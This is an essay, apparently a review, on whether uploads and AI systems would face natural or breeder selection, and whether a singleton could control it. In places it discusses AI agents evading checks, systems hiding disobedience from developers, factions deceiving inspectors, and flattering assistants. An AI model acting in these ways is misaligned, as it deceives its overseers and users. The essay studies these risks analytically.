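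Economists disagree about whether machines that can do every job would push human wages down to subsistence. In the model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages first rise with computer productivity, because the machines complement human workers, and can later fall as fast as computer prices when the machines replace the workers. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that technical progress might hold wages up for a while, but that land and energy would eventually become the limits and human wages would very plausibly fall below subsistence. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that wages rise in the most straightforward models, because people still gain from trade with machines that are better at some things than at others, but it allows that wages might fall to zero.

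That disagreement matters less for uploads. The human population does not grow quickly when wages rise, whereas any upload wage above the cost of running a copy is a reason to make another copy. If better technology doubled what an upload could earn, the gain would last only until new copies brought wages back down. But the argument assumes that copying responds to wages, and somebody could prevent that.

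### What would happen to those who did not copy

In Hanson's world, someone who lived on wages and refused to make copies would struggle. This would include most people with biological bodies, since by Gizmodo's account uploads would earn far less than a human needs to survive. But Hanson expected total wealth to grow even as wages fell, so people who owned shares in the firms that lent money to uploads could stop working and get steadily richer. He thought that a person who uploaded and resisted copying could become effectively immortal, but that those who did not want to be copied many times should accept leaving a "rich but marginalized lineage", with a declining share of both population and total wealth.

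This is a much milder fate than the one in *Transcend Or Die*, although both assume that selection continues. That post allows for only two possible futures: either beings who have given up expansion force everyone else to do the same, or expansionists fight each other across the universe. Hanson's rich minority is a third possibility, but it depends on institutions, because uploads would have to repay their loans and respect other people's property even when they vastly outnumbered the owners.

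Abstainers would also have to replace their losses. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of irrecoverable destruction every year and they made no replacements, half would be gone in about 7,000 years, even without competition. An upload that restores a backup after an accident keeps its numbers constant without becoming an expansionist.

Whether marginalisation is a loss depends on what the abstainers wanted. *Transcend Or Die* describes them as playing to lose, but a being that never wanted descendants has not failed if others have more. *Evolution and freedom* raises a similar objection to what it calls economic Darwinism, the argument that we might as well maximise money because agents who do so will come to dominate the market. We need not share the values of a probable future society, and the likely defeat of a cause is no reason to change sides. Still, an abstainer with goals for the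 wider world, such as preserving forests or preventing suffering, would have reason to worry if only one per cent of the population were on its side.

### Selection and the cultures of digital minds

Hanson has since argued that digital minds would face much stronger selection than people do now. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* starts from his worry about present-day human societies. By cultural drift he means changes in a culture's norms and values that selection doesn't steer. This is broader than drift in biology because it includes norm changes that activists deliberately bring about. He believes that over the past few centuries cultures have come to drift faster and vary less, while selection on them has become much weaker. He sees falling fertility as one result. If populations shrink, he expects innovation to slow to a stop, after about as much further progress as earlier rates would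 have produced in a little over half a century.

Artificial intelligences or uploads might arrive in time to replace the missing people, but they would get their norms from us and might drift in the same way. Hanson still expects the selection pressure on them to be far greater. Factories could make them faster than their economy grew, so "if regulation allows that", their wages would quickly fall to subsistence. They could then succumb to poverty, disease and war as easily as people did several centuries ago. Even in a virtual world without disease, poverty would be enough, because an upload that cannot pay for its hardware stops running.

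This is good evidence that selection among individual uploads would be strong if Hanson is right about wages, but it is weaker evidence about selection among their cultures. He holds that some norms are hard to vary among people who deal with each other every day, so better versions spread only when whole cultures out-compete others. If all uploads shared one culture, selection would have no variance between cultures to act on, however poor the uploads were. Hanson thinks digital minds could become either more or less culturally varied. Cheap communication and crowded cities would push them towards a single world culture, but their cultures might diverge if different groups handled the transition from biological humans differently. He also expects that humans, out of hostility and fear of misaligned machines, might control digital minds too strictly for them to form cultures of their own,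 which he considers a neglected downside of work on AI safety.

### Inheritance, ownership and law

Hanson's prediction about values depends on uploads passing their values on. He thinks copying does this far more reliably than parenthood, which must be true at the moment of copying. But the copies diverge afterwards. Hanson expects values to shift with age and in extreme circumstances, and he suspects that a member of a million-copy family would try especially hard to be different from the others.

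Such changes could limit a takeover, as they did in the city where 45 per cent of the expansionists' successors lost the taste for expansion and the expansionist share stayed at 10 per cent. More generally, if a fraction m of the expansionists become abstainers after each doubling, and m is less than a half, the expansionist share settles at 1 − 2m. If a tenth convert each time, expansionists level off at 80 per cent of the population, and if three-tenths do, at 40 per cent. If half convert, their number stops growing and their share falls towards zero. Expansionists might therefore never take over, even without a law against copying, if their successors lose the taste for expansion often enough. The wage argument is less easily avoided in this way, because the contract lawyer never had a taste for copies. Her copies spread because they were good at their job and willing to do it for low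 pay, and an upload's copies would start with its skills as well as its desires.

She agreed to be copied, but in other cases someone else would decide, and an upload's own wish for descendants would have little or no effect on how many it had. Hanson suggests that some copy families might decide centrally how many members to have, in order to keep their prices up, so individual copies could not multiply freely. Investors would look for the candidates most likely to repay a loan. Pirates who stole a single copy might run millions more as slaves, which would give the victim enormous fitness even though it would be miserable.

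Selection continues in all these cases, but it favours the traits that the decision-makers want. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, gives docility, obedience and non-aggression as examples, and questions whether even a ruthless market would favour selfish machines while intelligent planners did the choosing. It accepts Hendrycks's warning about superintelligent AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. In *Theories Of Unnatural Selection*, Hanson grants that natural selection of the sort Earth has seen for billions of years will basically end, because competing firms will design future systems from elements that they take from many sources and mostly pay for. Hanson and Ćirković therefore agree that the old process stops, but they disagree about whether competition will still determine which of the new designs become common.

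Laws might restrict copying, but many would only change what selection favours. Hanson thought that a ban in one country would merely delay uploading until another country allowed it, and that people might copy themselves in secret even under a world government. He preferred to tax copies and give the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose out. An annual tax of 5,000 dollars per copy would raise the lowest price at which Ada could work from 50 dollars a set to 100. Ben would then earn 9,500 dollars against costs of 10,000, so he would still lose to her. Hanson agreed in his Gizmodo interview that minimum-wage laws could force wages up. Employers who had to pay every upload 20,000 dollars would no longer favour those willing to live on less, but they would still choose the fastest. To remove selection altogether, a law would have to equalise the number of copies, as the one-copy rule does,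 and someone would have to enforce it everywhere.

In *Biting Evolution Bullets*, Hanson accepts that a strong and long-lasting central government might prevent the variation among colonists on which selection would act, though at the risk of totalitarian rule. Ćirković had cited the fear of totalitarianism as a reason not to expand, because rulers with large forces for colonising space might turn them on their own citizens. Hanson thinks this is exactly backward, since keeping everyone at home would take an extremely powerful government.

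## The view that only coordination can stop selection

Hanson saw a strong central government mainly as a danger, but Nick Bostrom had already considered one as a remedy. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom agrees that the fitter kinds of upload would spread if nobody intervened, but sees no principle that prevents intelligent beings from intervening. He argues that they could intervene reliably only by forming a singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level.

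### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom begins with what he calls the Panglossian view, that we can trust evolution to continue in desirable directions because it has led from single cells to conscious beings with language and science. He replies that this record may owe a great deal to luck, which we would be badly placed to notice. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, anyone able to wonder about it would live on one of the others and look back on an unbroken run of success. Even if intelligence was almost bound to arise, the traits that helped our ancestors reproduce may not help uploads.

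In one scenario, uploads gradually outsource their own minds. An upload with accounts to do buys time on an arithmetic module, a part of another mind that is better at sums. Later it hires one module to put its thoughts into words and another to make its personal decisions. More efficient competitors slowly displace uploads who prefer to do their own thinking. Eventually the economy may consist of modules and combinations of modules, with more wealth and ability than any society has today but nobody conscious in it. Bostrom objects to this outcome because nobody would be left to benefit. He does not object to machines as such, because he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

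In the other scenario, the workers are still conscious but have lost everything that isn't economically productive. Bostrom's examples include humour, love, games, art, sport, friendship and other things people enjoy for their own sake. Enjoying these things was adaptive in the past, but fitness in an upload economy might depend on constant drudgery to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

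Some of these activities might survive as advertisements. A peacock's tail shows peahens that its owner is healthy enough to carry it, and people may dance and joke partly to display qualities that are hard to fake. Bostrom doubts that many would survive this way. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads would not need because they reproduce by copying. An auditor who can inspect a mind directly can also verify its qualities more easily than by relying on a display. And some displays are of doubtful value, such as the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed their own wealth.

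Bostrom does not predict either scenario. The first requires that unconscious modules could do everything a conscious mind does, and do it more efficiently. He grants that the most efficient minds might be roughly human, for example if a mathematics module works well only with a language module made to fit it. He thinks we have no strong reason to believe or to deny that evolution would go this way by default. If open selection favoured conscious and playful minds, nobody would need to stop it. He therefore concludes that only a singleton could protect what we value if open selection would otherwise eliminate it.

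### Why local control would fail

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they remain conscious and keep interests they enjoy for their own sake, and he contrasts them with agents that do whatever maximises their fitness. A eudaemonic upload may copy itself, but it uses for music or company some of the resources that a fitness-maximiser would use to make more copies. If this makes such uploads less fit, their share of the population will keep shrinking. Bostrom thinks this can be prevented only by stopping fitness-maximisers from arising or by changing the conditions so that eudaemonic agents are at least as fit.

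Bostrom rejects preventing new kinds of mind from appearing as a general solution. Uploads could check their copies for errors, but new kinds of mind would still appear when uploads exchanged modules, acquired new abilities, matured or took up new ideas. Preventing this would require a ban on all such experiments, which he finds unattractive. A ban would also come too late, because some people alive now would happily make many copies of themselves and give up their leisure to do it.

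Changing the conditions is more promising. Suppose that each mind in the upload city needs hardware costing 5,000 dollars a year and spends anything left over on copies. A hobbyist, who does its own thinking, earns 5,400 dollars, and an outsourcer earns 6,000. Hobbyists therefore multiply by 1.08 a year and outsourcers by 1.20. An annual tax of 600 dollars on each outsourcer brings both to 1.08, and the selection term in the Price equation falls to zero. With a higher tax, the hobbyists' share of the population would grow. The city can do this without banning outsourcers, so it keeps them for the work they do best. Bostrom would want this, since he regards many non-eudaemonic agents as harmless or useful.

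The higher tax is breeder selection, so Bostrom is mostly proposing to steer selection rather than end it.

But if the city spends the tax revenue on parks, its population grows by 8 per cent a year, while that of an untaxed city of outsourcers grows by 20 per cent. Even if the taxed city starts with 99 per cent of all uploads, the untaxed one overtakes it after about 44 years. Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that a local power can control selection among its own members, but unless its policy also happens to maximise its output, selection will "simply reemerge at a higher level", among the powers themselves. A city that foresees this may abolish its tax long before its rival overtakes it.

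Bostrom considers whether a free market could protect eudaemonic agents instead, since people who value them could pay for them. He doubts it could, because powerful competitors might steal from them or get the law changed in their favour, and because their descendants might lose the old values. People might also leave the cost to others. A million uploads might all want happy beings to exist in the far future, but each would reason that its contribution would make no difference.

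He also thinks the eudaemonic side might survive an open war over resources. Some of its members might join the winning coalition, and if advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, those members would be safe for good. But he points out that a permanent alliance with no rivals would itself be a singleton, and that war is a destructive and risky way to form one.

The argument is strong for cities that compete for the same electricity or territory. It is weaker for a city that owns its power supply and can defend it, because that city's share of the total population could fall to one per cent without it losing a resident. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, since the fitness-maximisers would use up space and matter that could have supported better lives. His judgement depends on the value he places on unclaimed resources, and someone who cares only about the existing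 city need not share it.

### What a singleton would have to do

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom says a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify, and so could a moral code that everyone accepts and enforces on everyone else. A singleton's members could have quite different goals, as citizens of a democracy do now.

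A singleton would need authority over copying to control selection. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group on one of Bostrom's later books, a participant suggested a fairly light form of this authority. The law would treat a lineage, meaning an upload and all its copies, as one citizen with one vote and one basic income, whether it had one member or 30,000. Each lineage would have to support its own copies. Another participant replied that lineages that kept many poor copies might still make up most of the population, and that only a body with a monopoly on power, which is to say a singleton, could enforce the rules.

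Somebody would also have to catch cheats. Outsourcers who evade the 600-dollar tax multiply by 1.20 a year, while everyone else multiplies by 1.08. If inspectors remove a fraction d of the evaders each year, evaders multiply by 1.20 × (1 − d), so their share of the population falls only if d is more than 1 − 1.08/1.20, or a tenth. This threshold rises with the growth advantage from evasion.

The inspectors must themselves remain loyal to the singleton's original aims for as long as selection is to be controlled. The singleton must also have no rivals, or selection among powers will begin again. These last two requirements are much harder to meet than the first two because even a brief failure may be irreversible.

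### Whether digital institutions could last

No human government has lasted anything like a million years. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence could let people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen aim for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They call it lock-in when an important feature of the future, such as the values of those in power, goes from uncertain to largely settled.

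They start from the causes of past instability. Foreigners invade, leaders die, new technologies favour new values, and soldiers or officials desert the regime. A worldwide institution would face no foreign invaders. Its digital staff would not age, and it could keep copies of them in so many places that no local accident could destroy them all. It would not need the cooperation of anyone who might desert. Ageing may matter less than this suggests, since the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without it, according to one analysis they mention.

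Error-correcting codes can preserve a stored aim almost perfectly, but they do not prevent a mind from changing as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping the original minds in storage and starting fresh copies to judge difficult cases. Copies who knew less could supervise those who had learned more, and the institution could put important decisions to a vote among copies that had heard the facts in different orders. If each copy had an independent one in ten chance of erring, a majority of three would err 2.8 per cent of the time, and a majority of eleven about 0.03 per cent. Voting corrects only random errors, so it will not help if every copy accepts an argument for abandoning the original aim. The institution could guard against this by forbidding such arguments and, in the extreme case, by halting philosophy and technological progress altogether.

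Over such long periods, even small risks add up. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have a one in 10,000 chance of ending or permanently crippling civilisation this century. If that risk stayed constant, civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years and about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting ten million. They expect a civilisation of AIs to be much hardier than ours, partly because it would not depend on crops. The risk could also fall over time. If an institution had a one per cent chance of failing in its first century, and that risk halved every century, its chance of ever failing would be less than two per cent. Whether permanent control is feasible therefore depends on whether safety keeps improving, and nobody can yet show that it would.

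Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storing values and resisting attack than about keeping AI systems loyal. They acknowledge that nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to control what advanced AI systems try to do, though they think a dominant institution could manage with slow and expensive solutions because it would have no competitors. They also discuss what is feasible, which may differ from what is likely. In the blog post *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky had listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his own argument about the future, and described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is far more detailed, but it assumes that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance. It therefore gives much more reason to think that a singleton could survive than that one will form.

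### Superorganisms as rulers and police

Selection itself might produce groups capable of forming a singleton. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes "superorganisms", groups of related uploads willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. A superorganism could save a worker's mind at its most alert, start a fresh copy for every short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output several times for tasks under an hour. A superorganism could also test different teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best results. Uploads who objected to deletion could not work like this, and with wages near the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid them.

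The method that makes such workers productive would also keep them loyal. A copy that works for an hour has little time to change its mind, and its replacement starts from the same saved state. A government could fill its army, civil service and police with billions of copies whose motives it had tested thoroughly. Shulman suggests that each of the other residents could have one of these copies watching them. In the upload city, a watcher would need about as much hardware as the upload it watched, so the watchers would use half of the city's computing power. A city with rivals could hardly spare that much, but a singleton could. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

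Shulman proposes that superorganisms that distrust each other could jointly police a treaty. Each would send copies to a shared inspection team, which could pass on only short public messages and would be regularly reset to a saved state. By extending such treaties, the superorganisms might form a singleton without conquest.

But the joint software would have to work as agreed, which may be hard to check. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI describes a 2015 contest to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked correct to expert readers but secretly gave false results. The winning program could identify an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

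Hanson replied to Shulman in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observes that shared values are common in small groups, such as teams, and rare in large ones, such as nations. He expects the same among uploads, because parts of a large system have to adapt to different circumstances. He adds that constant resetting would slow innovation, since workers could not easily combine what they had learned. The copy that was best on average might also be much worse at each job than a specialist. He thinks property rights and contracts would provide most of the benefits. For instance, a copy could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

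Hanson's objections are good reasons to doubt that superorganisms would take over the whole economy. They are weaker against a police force of identical copies, because an established singleton would need loyal police more than inventive ones. But the singleton would first have to become established, and Shulman warns that competition might have greatly changed the uploads' values by then. He recommends choosing the earliest uploads carefully, so that whatever world order they later form will still have something in common with human values.

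### Cells, bodies and cancer

A human body contains tens of trillions of cells, whose distant ancestors lived and reproduced independently. Nearly all of these cells now divide only as the body requires. When formerly independent things become parts of a new unit of selection, biologists call the change an evolutionary transition in individuality. Similar transitions joined genes into chromosomes and insects into colonies.

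Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, explains how groups of cells could begin to evolve as groups. To do so they must vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, but the first clumps of cells could do none of this by themselves. He proposes that the environment can do it for them, which he calls ecological scaffolding. He imagines a pond where cells need oxygen from the surface and can reach it only by clinging to reeds. One cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat. When a mat becomes too heavy and sinks, a cell from another mat may take over the empty reed. The spacing of the reeds keeps the mats distinct, and each new mat resembles the one it came from because it grows from a single cell. Mats compete to colonise reeds, so cells that grow slowly but make a stronger glue can do better in the long run than cells that grow fast and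 sink their mat.

Rainey also reports an experiment in which his colleagues filled 60 wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which together look yellow. The green ones grew slightly faster. Every 48 hours the experimenters discarded half of the communities and started two new ones from each survivor, with about 100 cells each. When they chose the survivors at random, green had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to yellow, both colours persisted. Chance alone would typically shift the proportion in a sample of 100 cells by about five percentage points, and selection for yellow was strong enough to correct for both that and green's faster growth.

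This supports Bostrom's claim that an outside authority can hold back a fitter type indefinitely by changing the conditions of reproduction. But the experimenters had 60 communities and could discard 30 at a time, whereas there would be only one singleton. Bodies became good at restraining their cells because bodies that failed left fewer offspring, and a singleton would not have gone through such selection. Its designers would have to rely on foresight and simulation, and on repairing mistakes before they became serious.

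Even bodies sometimes fail to control their cells. When mutations cause a cell to keep dividing despite signals to stop, its descendants multiply at the body's expense and form a cancer. Selection among cells can then favour those that grow fastest, although they usually die with the patient. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) discusses exceptions in dogs, Tasmanian devils and several kinds of shellfish, where cancer cells have spread from one animal to another and become independent lineages that have long outlived the animals they came from.

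The equivalent of cancer inside a singleton would be a faction that copied itself against the rules or favoured its own members when distributing resources. Most animals begin life as a single cell, which removes most of the variation that arose among the parent's cells. Defenders of the singleton can argue that resetting officials to a saved state, as often as every hour, would have a similar effect. But a faction of intelligent uploads could plan, which cancer cells cannot do. It could behave well while inspectors were watching and recruit some of them. The singleton would also have to stop every such faction for a million years, whereas a body has to suppress cancer for only a few decades.

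Suppressing competition among cells did not end natural selection, because bodies went on competing with each other. Bostrom expects local powers to do the same. A unit with no competitors would be new. As Assadi notes, no organism has included all of life, at least since life began, and no state has ever ruled the whole world.

Rainey thinks humans and AI might undergo a further transition together. If a society required everyone to carry an AI device and gave each child's device a copy of the parents' algorithms, selection could act on the person and device as a unit. He worries that somebody might arrange this for malicious purposes. He also describes centralised AI systems that persist and improve without reproducing. Natural selection could not act on such a system, because it would not belong to a population of competitors, but the system could still affect which humans had descendants.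 A singleton run by a machine might be a system of this kind.

### Stagnation and tyranny

Competition corrects some mistakes. Bostrom notes that if one state stagnates, others may overtake it, its people can leave, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who fears that a world dictatorship would find stagnation useful, because "avoid all change" is easier to follow than a rule that distinguishes safe changes from dangerous ones. Assadi also mentions Hanson's worry that a world government would rot, as firms, legal systems and software tend to do.

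Bostrom answers that a singleton could maintain a variety of societies within its borders and even use evolutionary methods to increase diversity. This would help with stagnation, but it would also supply the variation that selection acts on, so the singleton would have to allow some kinds of competition between societies and prevent others. To do this, it would have to predict which new practices were likely to spread at the expense of what it wanted to protect.

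Tyranny is harder to rule out. Shulman writes that his incorruptible police could enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that would resist all change except the kinds people had approved in advance, such as changes made by voting or moral reflection. That seems the best available answer, but if every copy of an upload had a vote, an expansionist could win an election by making enough copies, and could then repeal the limits on copying. A democratic singleton would have to settle who counts as a voter before it could safely put other questions to a vote. Bostrom acknowledges that one might accept his whole argument and still think it unwise to work towards a singleton now.

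### Outside rivals and strong defence

By Bostrom's definition, a government of the Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. Enforcing laws across interstellar distances would be difficult, so he suggests sending out only colonists who fundamentally want to obey the basic laws and to create descendants who want the same. The singleton could postpone wide settlement of space until it knew how to ensure this. It would also have to stop anyone else from leaving, since a single ship of expansionists could found a rival power. It could not control alien civilisations. Finnveden and colleagues think we will probably not meet any for billions of years, and that what happened then would depend on whether territory was easier to attack or to defend.

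Assadi discusses defence in more detail. He is concerned about an "evolutionary future", in which competition leads the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the historical example of early farmers, who were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more disease. Their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. He thinks a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent an evolutionary future.

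Cooperation can work without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat moved to the next place every day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. A worldwide arrangement of this kind would count as a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense if it were stable enough to control copying, so on this point he and Assadi differ mainly in vocabulary.

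Strong defence is an alternative to coordination. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, the islanders could remain hunter-gatherers however many farmers there were on the mainland. In the distant future, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so that none can reach another. Assadi suggests that groups whose values put them at a competitive disadvantage might compete hard until they had secured a territory, and then live as they liked. They would have to keep their values but wait to act on them. Their defensive advantage would also have to last, and the Andaman Islanders lost much of theirs when navigation improved.

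Assadi also uses his three conditions to set a minimum on the probability of an evolutionary future, assuming that nothing else could prevent one. The minimum is the chance that there is no world government, multiplied by the chance that cooperation then fails, multiplied by the chance that defence then fails as well. If each of these chances is one half, the probability is at least one in eight. It could be much higher, because a world government might exist without controlling competition.

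Secure borders would not stop selection inside them. Even if no enemy could breach its defences, the upload city would still need to control copying, catch cheats and keep its inspectors loyal. Strong defence would only remove the need to persuade or conquer everyone else, so a world of many secure cities could do without a single world order if each city governed its own reproduction.

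## The view that designed minds are bred, not naturally selected

Companies decide which of today's AI systems to train, copy and retire, much as farmers decide which cows to breed. This control doesn't require a singleton. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich conclude that AI systems evolve under breeder selection, which gives us no good reason to expect them to become selfish or hungry for power. They were responding to Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition would produce such systems.

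### Hendrycks on competition between AI systems

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Firms, armies and private users want different things from their agents (AI systems that act with some independence), so the agents will vary. New systems will resemble old ones because developers modify earlier versions or, when training from scratch, reuse designs and data that worked before. People will copy the cheaper and more accurate systems more often. An AI doesn't have to copy itself for this to happen. Web browsers don't copy themselves, but Google's Chrome spread as its developers added features that users wanted, while Internet Explorer lost its users and Microsoft built a replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

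Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish systems, meaning ones that spread their own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. He imagines one agent told never to break the law and another told not to get caught breaking it. The second has all the first's options and some extra ones, so it will sometimes do better, and other firms will copy it. He also expects firms to stop checking an agent's work after months without a mistake, and to keep the agents that would be most inconvenient to switch off.

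How far the less scrupulous agents spread would depend on enforcement, as it did for the tax evaders in the upload city.

Some historical evidence supports Hendrycks's claim that competition can reduce safety. Engineers could read and explain the rules inside Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its reasoning was much harder to inspect. Language models later acquired abilities that their makers had not planned and sometimes discovered only after release. Developers accepted the loss of transparency because the opaque systems performed better. This is a case of selection against a safety property, though it does not show that the systems became more selfish.

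Hendrycks argues that Lewontin's conditions guarantee that selection will act on AI, and that only the strength of selection is in doubt. He expects it to be strong if there are many varied systems, they adapt quickly, and firms or countries compete fiercely.

### How Darwinian a process is

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but think the conditions are too weak to show what will evolve. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which places every evolving population in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. One is copying fidelity, which should be high but not perfect. Another is whether small changes in design usually cause small changes in success, so that a lineage can improve step by step. A third is how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than on luck. Textbook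 cases of natural selection score well on all three. Empires are a marginal case because they grow at different rates but don't clearly have offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they multiply but do not mutate.

AI systems differ from the textbook cases in several ways. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, so a useful technique can spread through the industry without its inventor driving anyone else out. Engineers can replace a whole design instead of altering it slightly. Above all, intelligent agents choose which variations to try and which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the second choice matters more, because a selector who wants obedient systems can get them even from random variations.

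A population can be less Darwinian in Godfrey-Smith's sense and still evolve very quickly, because this framework does not measure the strength of selection. Selection by breeders can be as strong as natural selection, and dog breeders have changed their animals faster than natural selection usually changes a species.

### Domestication

Biologists usually call an animal population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this criterion, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Breeders of many kinds of dog killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding. This selection met Lewontin's conditions, but it made the dogs meek and obedient rather than selfish.

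Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which covers dog breeding, to show that selection will act on AI. He then predicts selfishness from the behaviour of animals such as lions and cuckoos, which evolved without a breeder. Hendrycks had considered the distinction in an appendix and set it aside. He wrote that people nominally in control tend to select whatever keeps them competitive, and that on this view "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

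Whether breeding differs from natural selection depends on how much freedom the breeders have. If every firm must choose the same ruthless agent or go bankrupt, the firms' preferences make no difference, and the market determines which agents survive, just as a hard winter determines which deer survive. But if customers and regulators reward safe agents, a firm can breed them and prosper.

Boudry and Friederich cite aviation as evidence that markets can reward safety. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete for customers, because passengers care about safety, airlines advertise their safety records and governments regulate the industry. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures at the airline, legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, despite early predictions that competition would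 erode its standards.

The comparison works less well where the buyer of a technology is not the person it endangers. Airline passengers choose safe airlines because they would be on board in a crash. A firm that buys a deceptive sales agent profits at its customers' expense, so it has a reason to choose an honest one only if deception could bring legal penalties or damage its reputation. Boudry and Friederich themselves list two other differences. AI has so many uses that regulators can't foresee every way it might fail, and even its makers don't fully understand how it works. They answer the second point by noting that farmers bred crops long before anyone understood genetics, although some potato varieties unexpectedly turned out to be poisonous.

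They claim we should predict a domesticated AI's traits from what its breeders want. They do not claim that such an AI would be safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

An intelligent system might, however, work out what traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would need some selfishness before it had a motive to pretend, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to explain. For selection to produce deceptive selfishness, the trait would also have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good objection to the idea that selection would create the first deceivers, but selection can also spread a trait that arose in some other way, such as through flawed training. Suppose developers discard nine in ten openly disobedient systems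 but only one in ten of those that hide their disobedience. Each round of inspection then multiplies the ratio of hidden to open disobedience by nine. Systems that hide their disobedience still become rarer relative to obedient ones, which developers never discard, unless hiding it comes with some compensating advantage, such as higher test scores.

The reassurance in *The Selfish Machine* applies only while AI systems stay domesticated. When animals escape and regain control of their own reproduction, they become feral and natural selection resumes. This is why Boudry and Friederich share Hendrycks's fear of AI systems that reproduce without supervision. Domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in the wild, as the biology review *Getting Back to Nature* describes, but many have gone feral anyway.

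Boudry and Friederich still think that blind selection is declining. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals, and people increasingly decide how both reproduce. But this figure covers only mammals, and bacteria on livestock farms have evolved resistance to antibiotics without farmers intending it.

### The exchange over evolvable AI

In an April 2026 article in PNAS, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels used evidence of this kind to argue that AI might escape its breeders. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* carries the abstract. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios correspond to breeder selection and open selection. Tierra, an experiment in which programs copied themselves and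 competed for memory, was a small example of the ecosystem scenario.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry welcomed the distinction but denied that AI was close to moving from one scenario to the other. He says in *What Does AI Want?* that he then condensed the essay into a commentary for PNAS, which appeared as "Domesticated, not feral".

Müller and his co-authors disagree with Boudry, for example, about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests whether the result is useful. The agents also become better at modifying themselves. Müller and his co-authors think such techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that an agent's chance of leaving offspring depends largely on its scores on two sets of programming problems that humans chose. By the definition both sides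 accept, he is right that this is still breeding.

#### Many breeders

Müller and his co-authors object that *The Selfish Machine* assumes central control. Anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model, whose internal parameters are free to download. A developer may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for models that hold people's attention, and a criminal for models that get past filters. They think this is more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders with no common plan. He adds that breeders with different tastes should make AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type.

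Selection by many users is still breeding, but it can produce a result that none of them chose. Suppose that half of all AI assistants flatter their users and half are blunt, and that users make 55 copies of each flattering assistant for every 45 of each blunt one. After ten rounds of copying, 88 per cent of assistants will be flatterers, although no user intended this. Darwin called this "unconscious selection". Having many breeders prevents it only if their tastes differ on the trait in question.

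Boudry compares such cases to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive, and says the harm comes from human aims, not blind evolution. That is a fair description, and it means we can't infer that a system is good for people just because people selected it.

#### Selection for intelligence

Farmers have mostly selected animals and plants for traits that don't affect whether humans can control them, such as coat colour or the taste of milk. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, Müller and his co-authors think the comparison with domestication fails because developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and humans control other species through superior cognitive ability. They add that an organism can be dangerous without being clever, since the rabies virus manipulates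 mammals without having a mind.

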